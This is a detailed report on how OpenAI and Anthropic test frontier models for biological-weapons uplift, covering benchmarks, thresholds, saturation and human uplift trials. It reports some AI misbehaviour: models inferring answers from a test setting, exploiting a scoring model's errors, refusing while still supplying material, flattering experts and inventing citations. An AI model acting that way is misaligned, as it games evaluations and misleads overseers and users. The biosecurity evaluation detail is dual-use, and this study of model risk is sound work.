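None of the models has passed any of these tests. OpenAI argues that low scores are informative because a task like SHP2 is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that can't do the easier task is unlikely to manage the harder one. Using low scores to rule out a capability in this way depends on the tests working as intended.

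In the protein test, the model was not supposed to know how many of the five proteins worked, but OpenAI found that some intermediate versions of a model had inferred the number from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". In April, OpenAI counted a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. A model that knew there was one right answer and guessed at random on each attempt would have solved 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the tasks, which is above the 50% threshold OpenAI was using at the time.

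A model that picked one protein at random would be right a fifth of the time, so GPT-5.5 and Astra, which scored near zero, probably named several proteins or none. Their scores therefore show little about whether they could have ranked the five correctly.

The DNA test had a different problem. Another AI system scored it by predicting how strongly a protein would attach to a DNA sequence, so a model could raise its score by exploiting that system's mistakes, without any improvement in real biology. OpenAI retired both tests in September 2026.

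The AAV test remains, and three successive models have scored almost the same on it. The models may have reached the limit of their ability, or noise in the laboratory measurements may limit how well any model can do. OpenAI gives a score for a simple baseline, 0.288, but does not estimate the best achievable score. If that best score were below the 0.60 threshold, no model could reach the threshold.

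### From Medium to High

In December 2024, OpenAI rated o1 Medium for biological risk because it could help experts with planning, but considered the danger limited because such experts already knew a great deal. To assess the risk from new threats, it asked specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security in the life sciences, to test o1 in 34 scenarios. They rated 22 Medium and 12 Low, and did not find that o1 helped much more than existing resources in designing feasible new threats.

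In early 2025 OpenAI also rated deep research Medium, but warned that several of its tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known threats. It expected models to reach that point soon. It was strengthening its safeguards and urged others to prepare, for example by improving the physical security of dangerous materials. In April it repeated the warning for o3 and o4-mini and concluded that neither had reached High capability.

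OpenAI changed course in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the agent as High capability while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that each recent gain had been small, but that several small gains could together cross the threshold.

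The agent's test results alone would not have required this decision. It did no better than earlier models on the virology test, and it still scored below the consensus on the tacit-knowledge test and below the median expert on the open-ended ProtocolQA. The new evidence came mainly from human testers. SecureBio's testers found the agent about as good as o3 on most tasks but better at those that required combining many sources, an ability they thought would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

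OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They gave it an average of about 7.7 out of 10 for success on the tasks they tried. They thought it would help graduate students and scientists from other fields most, and that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement. It still gave wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. These findings count more against a High classification than for it, because the threshold concerns novices, although the experts worried about a resourceful novice who persisted.

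In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High, again without definitive evidence. OpenAI wrote that the model was still "on the cusp" and that it was taking this step mainly to prepare for later updates that might be more capable. SecureBio had found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3, and the two performed nearly the same on OpenAI's own tests, yet OpenAI had concluded in April that o3 was not High. The company's tolerance for uncertainty had changed more than the scores.

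The precaution has since become routine. In July 2026 OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, the first time it had put the smaller models in a family at that level. Results on three of the four tests for High were above the thresholds, and OpenAI said that laboratory studies of how much models help people might still change its conclusion. Astra also exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests.

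The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how much technical help GPT-5.5 gives biology experts and found no broad increase over the helpful-only GPT-5. SecureBio, another outside tester, concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Both findings concern experts more than novices, so neither shows whether the models meet OpenAI's definition of High.

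### What result would have changed the verdict?

Shortly before OpenAI's first High decision, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He argued that OpenAI had not explained how it concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp", what results would change its mind, or how it used test scores to estimate how much a model would help a novice. He wrote that o3 had nearly saturated the long-form test and matched or beat human experts on the other three tests. He thought these results suggested dangerous capability and certainly did not rule it out.

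Some of these claims overstate the scores. On the open-ended ProtocolQA, o3's only score above the median expert fell below it when OpenAI removed more contaminated results. On the tacit-knowledge test, o3 beat most individual experts but not their consensus. Stein-Perlman also wrote that deep research had solved 70% of OpenAI's professional hacking challenges without the internet, but the version that solved 70% had web access, and the version without it solved 47%.

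His main point still holds after these corrections. OpenAI's cards for o1 and o3 compare scores with expert baselines, but OpenAI did not say that beating any of those baselines would have led to a High verdict. Readers therefore could not check whether the company had followed its own rules or chosen the verdict it wanted. One reader of the post defended high standards for calling a model dangerous because tests leave out abilities that matter in practice, such as long-term memory. That is a reason to set a high threshold, but OpenAI could still have stated what the threshold was.

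OpenAI has a better reason for withholding other details. Publishing the tacit-knowledge questions would give attackers a list of the problems that stop people from succeeding, and it would contaminate the test for later models. A detailed account of which model helps most at which stage could also help attackers. These concerns don't apply to a cutoff such as 80% or 36.4%, which OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026 without revealing anything dangerous.

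The precautionary decisions also weaken the criticism, because the danger of unexplained thresholds is that a company will release a model with too little protection. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High, it applied stronger safeguards than the evidence strictly required. Waiting for definitive proof would have meant waiting for long laboratory studies or an attack. Stein-Perlman had doubted that test results would affect companies' safeguards much in practice. Within weeks OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, although no particular test result had prompted the change.

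By 2026 OpenAI had answered part of the criticism. The GPT-5.6 card gives an indicative threshold for each of the seven biology tests and the number of thresholds the models exceeded, but not the number they must exceed. GPT-5 was below the current thresholds on two of the four High tests and OpenAI still treated it as High, so there was no fixed rule in 2025, and three out of four is not necessarily the rule now. OpenAI also has not said what result in a laboratory study would make it withdraw the designation.

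These gaps matter more at the Critical level, where OpenAI has so far given the less cautious verdict. In July 2026 it concluded that GPT-5.6 was not Critical in biology, based on three tests, none of which the models passed, as well as expert probing and outside testing. Since April, after a survey of 20 experts, it had lowered the threshold for the protein test from 50% to 30% and raised the one for DNA design from 80% to 90%. The scores were so low that neither change affected the result. Two months later, OpenAI retired both tests because of their flaws, leaving only AAV packaging in use.

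## The Virology Capabilities Test, where models passed the experts with room left on the scale

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the four tests OpenAI uses for its High level in biology. It asks the kind of question a virologist takes to a colleague after an experiment has failed. Jasper Götting and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio published it in April 2025. By then OpenAI's o3 already scored about twice the average of the experts who took it, but it still got fewer than half of the questions right.

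### Writing questions that a search engine can't answer

SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at a conference, who had at least a year of graduate research experience and almost six years on average. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

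The questions cover virology methods that could be used for harmful or peaceful purposes, and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining techniques are all standard in beneficial research. A model that scores highly can therefore give specialist laboratory help that would be as useful to a vaccine researcher as to an attacker.

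Developers get the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* lists it among the test's supporters. VCT is less open than WMDP, which anyone can download, but more open than OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions, which only OpenAI can run. Several companies can therefore report scores on the same questions, and the answers are less likely to end up in training data than if the test were public.

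### Testing each expert on their own speciality

A virologist who has spent years on one technique may never have tried another, so SecureBio asked each expert to name their areas of expertise and gave them only questions from those areas. The experts still averaged only 22.1%, even though, as Ho and Berg noted, they could use the internet.

SecureBio compares a model with each expert only on the questions that expert answered, so the model gains no advantage from its breadth of knowledge. It then counts how many experts the model beat. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and ranked at the 81st percentile.

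The drawback is that some experts answered very few questions. In April 2026 SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat all but one of the experts on another of its tests, and that expert had answered only two questions. SecureBio still placed the model at the 100th percentile, which was sensible because a score on two questions is mostly luck.

### Two ways of marking

VCT has more than one format. In December 2024, OpenAI used a single-choice version, on which humans averaged about 40%. Even GPT-4o beat that average, and o1 scored 59%. Anthropic uses the strictest version, in which the model must select every true claim in a question and no false ones. The 22.1% human average comes from this version.

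Raw scores from the two formats are not comparable. o1 scored 59% in the other format, while Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% in the strict one. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks such results, lists o1's strict score as 35%. o1 scored roughly one and a half times the human average in both formats, so the format changed the scores much more than it changed the comparison with experts.

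Strict marking also makes models look further from perfect than they are. Suppose every question contains five claims, and a test-taker judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is

p⁵

An expert who judges 74% of the claims correctly would then score 22%, and a model that judges 86% correctly would score 48%. In this simplified case, Opus 4.6 misjudges about 14% of the claims, roughly half the experts' error rate, but still loses more than half the marks. Someone guessing at random would score about 3%.

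The table gives scores in the strict format. The scores for Anthropic's models come from the company's own tests, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The Claude Mythos Preview score is from *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of that model's system card.

| Model | Year | VCT score | Share of experts beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
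| o1 | 2024 | 35% | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 39.7% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 47.7% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 48.3% | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 57.4% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 2026 | 52.0% | all |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | about 54% | all |

### A decision line below every recent model

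Anthropic's threshold on this test is the average expert's score, 22.1%. Every model in the table scored far above that, including one from October 2024. OpenAI's threshold, the 80th-percentile expert's score, is higher, but Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched it in early 2025 and o3 was well above it. After that, a new flagship model's score could hardly have changed either company's conclusion, and could only have shown how far the model was above the threshold.

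Two months after SecureBio reported that o3 had beaten nearly all the virologists, Ho and Berg could still call VCT the one common biology test that was not saturated, because they were looking at how close the scores were to 100%. A safety team that had set its threshold at expert level would have considered the test saturated.

Models passed the median virologist before reasoning models arrived. The first to do so was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Later that year, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also not a reasoning model, outscored three quarters of the experts. Reasoning models then widened the lead. SecureBio had not yet written VCT when Gemini 1.5 Pro came out, so no one could have seen at the time that it beat the median expert.

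The rest of the scale can still rank models, within limits. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6 points more than Opus 4.5, or two questions out of 322. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points, but that margin measures how much the model's answers vary across at least ten runs of the same 322 questions. The score could easily have differed by five points on a different set of 322 questions.

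### What an expert average of 22% means

The experts averaged this low on questions in their own field, even with internet access. Strict marking is part of the reason, as the average was higher in the single-choice format. Images do not seem to be the cause, since the experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new open-weight model.

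The answer key may account for more. It records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve each problem. SecureBio had expected individual experts to be better at finding that consensus, and it thinks models do well because their training data contain the scattered advice of many specialists.

The five-claim example shows how much that could matter. If three experts who are each right about 74% of the claims take a majority vote on every claim, they get about 83% of the claims right and about 40% of the questions. Five experts would get about 54% of the questions right, roughly GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A real panel would gain less, because colleagues share training and make some of the same mistakes. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $37,000 to measure how a group of experts does on VCT (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025). A group score would be a better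 baseline for a laboratory where people can ask one another for help, though the individual average may be more accurate for a lone attacker.

The experts also had less time than they would in practice. In SecureBio's account, a virologist remembers taking pictures of cells and pages of notes to several colleagues before deciding what to try next. In the lab, a scientist can also repeat the experiment with one change. A written test doesn't allow that, so the experts' score of 22.1% probably understates how often a specialist would eventually solve the problem. The test also doesn't measure how much a model could help a user who came back with the result of the next attempt.

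Some of the answer key may be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and wondered how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick". Seth Donoughe, who led its AI group, argues in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that the rest of such a test's scale becomes unusable once models outperform the best scientists, because the scientists can no longer supply correct answers. He also reports that, when studied carefully, scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities and how much they agree with one another. If he is right about VCT, the experts' low average and the mistakes in the key have the same cause, and part of the scale above 57% may be out of reach for any model.

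As a remedy, Donoughe proposes asking for predictions that an experiment can check. OpenAI's tests on SHP2 and on viruses entering cells work this way. Donoughe concedes that this does not help judge new ideas or theories, whose value may take years to become clear. SecureBio has also announced a second version of VCT.

Whatever the experts' true level, outscoring them matters for safety only if a novice can use the model's advice. Beginners may not know enough to ask such questions, but SecureBio argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take them to the point where people usually get stuck, and that VCT covers the problems found there. Ho and Berg rated VCT above the other common biology tests but were still wary of inferring from any quiz that a model helps amateurs. The virologists' own habits show the gap between a model's score and its practical use. Almost all of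 SecureBio's participants expected a model this good to make them much more productive, but none of them was using one.

### From answering questions to doing tasks

SecureBio's next tests measure what a model can do with software tools. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that the aim is to test whether a model meaningfully expands harmful abilities, rather than just whether it knows biology.

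ABC-Bench has three computer-based tasks. In the first, the model designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer sequence. In the second, it designs DNA orders that get past the screening suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. In the third, it writes code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method. Software marks each answer against fixed criteria and gives partial credit, so scores don't depend on multiple-choice guessing or another model's opinion.

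For the human baseline in *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recruited biologists who had at least two years of Python programming experience and either a PhD or equivalent industry experience. They had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. They were not allowed to use AI, and the researchers checked this with screenshots. The biologists spent 175 hours in total.

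| Task | Experts (number who took it) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 33% (12) | 94% | 91% | 75% |
| Evading screening | 22% (13) | 78% | refused | 44% |
| Programming the robot | 20% (9) | 100% | 73% | 73% |

All eight models tested, including Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download, beat the median expert on every task they were willing to do. The leading models were already at or near the maximum score on two of the tasks when the paper came out. Agent tasks are closer to real work than quiz questions, but these ones did not leave more room for scores to rise. Models did worst on screening evasion, which has no published procedure, while the DNA design and robot tasks rely on published methods and public documentation.

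The expert scores are a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues admit that a biologist designing DNA would normally use a dedicated design program, but the experts in the test had to write code, and some lost marks through programming errors. They also suspect that the experts would have spent more time checking their answers if they had received feedback on earlier tasks. Because there were so few participants, the margin of error on their 33% average is about 24 points. Gemini's 94% is far above that range, but a score of 50% would not be clearly better than the experts' average.

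Liu and colleagues then checked the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the code from a kit's instructions, photographs of the robot's work surface and the positions of the materials. A human assistant passed error messages back until the code ran. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts joined the DNA correctly. The model did better than in simulation, apparently because there it often submitted code without checking it properly. The experiment shows that a good score on this task carries over to a real machine. It used a commercial kit and a competent assistant, so it does not show that a novice could do the same with a harder procedure.

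The other test, ABLE, measures whether an agent can use specialised biological AI programs. Its nine tasks follow a workflow for redesigning a protein, which includes planning, finding and preparing the protein's structure, choosing and running a design program, and ranking the results. The subject is dual-use, and SecureBio keeps the test for independent assessments instead of licensing it to developers. Only the planning, design generation and ranking tasks have expert baselines. In 2025, agents could operate the design programs well but applied their knowledge inconsistently across the workflow.

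### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

In April 2026 SecureBio spent a week testing two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The newer version was the first OpenAI model to beat all the experts on VCT. It also beat all the experts on two other fixed question sets, scoring 56.2% on molecular biology methods and 64.7% on especially dangerous human pathogens. On a fourth set, covering very rare specialist knowledge, it beat every expert except one who had answered only two questions.

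The agent results were harder to interpret. On ABC-Bench, GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks and outperformed the median expert, but it did not set a record on any. Its biological reasoning was strong, but it sometimes lost marks for simple mistakes such as bad indentation in its code. It fully or partly refused 23% of the screening evasion attempts and refused often on most of the ABLE tasks, which left too few complete attempts for SecureBio to draw firm conclusions about its ability there.

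The model's training still made it reluctant to answer after the filters were switched off. Counting refusals as failures lowers the score, but excluding them may leave an unrepresentative set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 100% on ABC-Bench's DNA design task after refusing more than half of the attempts. If it had tried and failed those, it would have scored below 50%.

GPT-5.5 sometimes helped even when it refused. It would decline an ABLE task, offer a safer alternative, and then include much of the answer to the original task. On the planning task, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks. A refusal on a capability test therefore doesn't always mean a score of zero. This behavior is also a safety concern in the released model, since a user might get useful material along with the refusal.

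Other testers have the same problem with filters. Wintermute et al. (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and scaffolds on ordinary biology research tasks and on tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the ordinary tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model began reasoning about the task.

Testing a helpful-only model removes most of this uncertainty, and SecureBio had one for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch version refused the screening task outright, while the helpful-only version scored higher on it than any model SecureBio had tested before. On most attempts, the helpful-only version found a known way past one commercial screening program. SecureBio judged that the method would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice, which the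 score does not reflect.

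## Anthropic's biological rule-out tests and the human trials that took over

SecureBio's virology test was one of ten biological risk evaluations that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold, the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, create, obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted only help beyond what 2023 tools could give. Anthropic had released its earlier models under ASL-2 safeguards because it could argue that they fell below this threshold, but it could no longer rule that threshold out for Opus 4.

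### The evidence on Opus 4

The ten evaluations included quizzes on virology and bioweapons, some LAB-Bench questions, tasks for AI agents, probing by experts and a trial with human participants. By then the quizzes provided little evidence of safety, because even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scored above Anthropic's threshold on the virology test.

In the long-form virology tasks, an agent works through the many steps of planning how to acquire a virus, including designing the workflow and the laboratory protocols. These tasks suited the decision better because Anthropic set two thresholds for them. A score below 50% is evidence that the model is below ASL-3, a score above 80% is evidence that it has reached ASL-3, and a score in between calls for more evaluation. Two models from later in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, scored above 80% on both tasks.

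The human trial came closer to the question in the policy. It was an uplift trial, which compares people with and without a model's help. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

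Groups this small make it hard to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold. In an invented example with nine people per group, the internet group averages 30 points and the assisted group 60, each with a standard deviation of 15. The assisted group scores twice as high, but the true ratio could plausibly be anything from about 1.4 to 2.9. A developer whose threshold for concern was 2.5 could neither rule out the danger nor confirm it.

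Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The main addition was a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. ASL-3 also requires stronger security against theft of the model. That month, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

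Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the classifiers had been off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. Such a gap matters more than it would have for an earlier model, because a company that cannot show a model is harmless depends on safeguards like these to justify releasing it.

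### The ASL-4 tests run out

In March 2025, Anthropic had added a higher biological threshold, ASL-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Such help could include designing novel weapons, greatly accelerating existing work or sharply lowering the technical barriers. Once ASL-3 safeguards were in place, the open question was whether a model had reached ASL-4.

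Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated, because they could no longer rule anything in or out. Anthropic listed LAB-Bench questions among its biology tests for Opus 4.5 but not for Opus 4.6. It kept three automated ASL-3 tests, mostly for comparison with earlier models. The table shows results from one of them, the long-form virology tasks, and from two tests aimed at ASL-4.

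| Test | Reference point | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, first virus | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 89% | 84.5% | 79% |
| Long-form virology, second virus | Same | 88% | 91.2% | 90% |
| Creative biology | Biology PhDs: 14% | 48.8% | 52.4% | 60.3% |
| Short computational biology tasks | Lower line on each of six tasks | Not all six | Not all six | All six |

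In the first row, Opus 4.6 scored ten points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on the first virus, even though Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date. Each figure is the best of five attempts, so one lucky or unlucky run can change it. Strictly, 79% falls in the middle zone, but Anthropic counted it as meeting the threshold, which is sensible given the noise.

Opus 4.6 failed only one of the ASL-3 tests, in which a model designs pieces of DNA that must assemble into a virus and also get past the screening software used by DNA suppliers. The test covers ten pathogens. Every model Anthropic tested produced designs that did one or the other, but none could reliably do both.

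The six computational tasks come from the company Faculty. They require a model to analyse and design biological material with specialist software, search large databases and fix its own errors. Answers can earn partial credit. Faculty helped set a lower and an upper threshold for each task, and a model below the lower threshold is probably not capable enough to worry about. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model above the lower threshold on all six, so the tasks could no longer rule out ASL-4.

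The automated tests still worked for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was released later that month and did not exceed the lower thresholds. Anthropic had also found that it did no better than Opus 4.6 on these tests, and released it under the same safeguards without new human trials. Comparing a model with one the company has already cleared is a reasonable use for an old test, but any mistake in assessing Opus 4.6 would carry over to Sonnet 4.6.

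The creative biology questions, written by SecureBio, ask for the kind of unusual knowledge needed to engineer harmless organisms in new ways. Biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset of them in a preliminary trial, while Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% on the whole set. Anthropic expected a model that did badly on the test to be no use for creative weapons work, but it did not treat Opus 4.6's score as evidence of ASL-4 ability because it did not know what score would correspond to real danger. It also warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which each model looks only slightly better than the last and nobody notices when one crosses an important line.

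Opus 4.6 also beat human experts on BioMysteryBench, a set of ordinary computational biology problems. Anthropic concluded that its automated ASL-4 tests were largely saturated and no longer provided meaningful evidence for ruling out the threshold. It had reached a similar conclusion about its hacking tests. In biology, models had mostly passed the cutoff scores used for decisions rather than reached the maximum scores, since a score of 60% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

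### Trials with biologists

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on uplift trials and expert probing to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached ASL-4. Both take time, so it ran them on a helpful-only version from an earlier point in training, and used the automated scores to check that this version was about as capable as the released one. The saturated tests were still useful for this comparison because most had room left to show a difference.

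In the creative biology trial, Anthropic split 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology into a group with Claude and a group with only the internet. Participants had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows, and several experts, including former government officials, graded the reports. Anthropic registered in advance that it would be concerned if the group with Claude did significantly better and at least some participants fully succeeded.

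The assisted group scored about twice as high as the control group. But the graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed, so the second part of the criterion was not met. That part matters because a doubling from 10 points to 20 would not give someone a working plan, while a doubling from 45 to 90 would. Anthropic found no significant difference between people using Opus 4.5 and people using Opus 4.6, but with about ten people in a group, the trial could have missed a moderate improvement.

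In the virology protocol trial, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric with 18 possible critical failures. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 8.4 with Opus 4. Anthropic gave this result as one of its reasons for clearing Opus 4.6, noting that the model had been slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

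The trials had different lengths, however. The table puts them in order of the time allowed.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score (out of 1) | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Scores were higher and failures fewer with each extra day participants had. The table would look much like this if the three models were equally helpful and people wrote better protocols when they had longer, so the trials do not show that Opus 4.6 was less useful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledged that the conditions might explain some of the differences. It is fairer to compare each assisted group with its own control group, which had the same number of days. The models helped on that comparison, since Anthropic reported significantly fewer critical failures with assistance.

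More than a dozen virologists, immunologists and other specialists also tested Opus 4.6. They found it good at summarising literature and producing many ideas quickly, but poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. It flattered them, invented citations and was overconfident. This agrees with the creative biology trial, where help with ideas did not lead to a convincing plan. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model for a week, but Anthropic did not publish the findings.

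### From 4.5 failures to 1.8

In earlier rounds of the virology protocol trial, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 critical failures out of 18 (25%) as an important signal of rising ability. For Opus 4.6, after further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 (10%) because it judged that this better represents the obstacles people meet when turning a complex protocol into laboratory work.

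There is some arithmetic in favour of this. If each of the 18 failures is equally likely and independent of the others, the chance that a protocol contains none of them is

(1 − f/18)^18

where f is the average number of failures. At the old line of 4.5, about one protocol in 180 would be free of critical failures. At 1.8 it would be about one in seven. If a single critical failure is enough to ruin the work, a model at the old line would almost never have produced a usable protocol.

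The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the mistakes. The ASL-4 threshold concerns state programmes, which have laboratories, trained staff and time. For them, a protocol with four serious errors may be a useful draft, and they can ask the model about each error as it comes up. The calculation also treats errors as independent, which underestimates the share of flawless protocols because errors tend to cluster in the weaker ones. A cautious developer might therefore have kept the old cutoff as a warning and added the new one above it.

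The move also weakens the trial as a rule-out test, because failing is less reassuring when passing requires almost faultless protocols.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would both have been on the safe side of either threshold, so Anthropic did not change the rule to clear a model that had already crossed it. But the change mattered for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose users averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2* of an online summary of its system card. That is just under the old threshold and far above the new one.

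### A staff survey replaces the AI research tests

Anthropic's tests of whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher saturated at the same time. In one test, the model had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. In another test, it sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, against a threshold of four-fold. It scored 0.612 on a second set of research tasks, where the threshold was 0.6.

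Opus 4.6 fell short on some tests. It passed 66% of the harder checks on a compiler it had to write, below the required 90%. It also solved an average of 21.2 out of 45 hard software problems meant for a lower level of ability, just under the 22.5 it needed. But Anthropic judged most of the research tests useless for ruling out the threshold and said it would probably stop running them.

The main evidence became the survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked whether, with three months of better tools and scaffolding, Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes. Some of their other answers seemed to contradict that view, such as doubts that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic found that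 all five had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as none out of 16.

The follow-up was reasonable because the contradictions were real. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers suggested danger, and some of the other eleven may have misread the question in the opposite direction. It would have been fairer to question everyone again, or to fix the wording and repeat the survey. Anthropic also hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would mean a model had reached the threshold. Its only guide was that such a model should get many positive answers in most areas of its work.

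Besides relying on the survey, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, which its policy would have required if the model had reached the threshold. This resembled the precaution it took with Opus 4. It took no similar precaution for ASL-4 in biology, although it admitted that the case for ruling out that threshold was "less clear" than it would like.

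### Hands-on skill

The biology trials described so far all ended with a written plan. Carrying out a good protocol still requires keeping cells alive, noticing contamination and repeating delicate steps until they work. If attackers mostly lack these skills, rising scores on written tests are weak evidence of greater danger. Anthropic is unsure how much this matters. Most experts it surveyed agreed that such know-how is important, but some thought that others overstate it as a barrier.

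The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology. The trial tested whether novices could use a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do, which strong benchmark scores had not settled (METR, 2026). Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's biology tests in 2024, was a senior author.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks, between June and August 2025, to complete a series of molecular biology tasks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers registered their plan in advance and assessed the results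 without knowing which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

This result supports the objection. Similar models were beating virologists on written tests, but almost no novice who used them could finish the work. The result does not show that the models were useless, because too few people in either group succeeded for the study to detect a modest improvement. The true success rate with a model could have been anything from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to almost three times as high.

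The intermediate steps are more informative. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with models did better on 16 of 17 steps. If the models made no difference and the steps were independent, a result at least that favourable to the model group would occur about once in 7,000 trials. That figure overstates the evidence because the steps are far from independent: a person who does well at an early one is likely to do well later. The pattern still suggests a real but limited benefit, which Active Site describes as a positive trend without statistical significance.

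Results differ for work done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. The models substantially improved novices' performance, to a level previously reached only by trained practitioners. Almost 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting information with harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. The two studies suggest that by mid-2025 models had made it much easier to know what to do, but that carrying it out remained the obstacle for beginners.

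Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold was about people with basic training, who are much like the participants in Active Site's trial, so the result casts some doubt on whether Opus 4 needed its extra safeguards. ASL-4 is about state programmes, which employ people who can already do the laboratory work. These programmes may instead lack the advice on design and planning that a model could give, and a trial with novices provides almost no evidence about whether that advice would help them.

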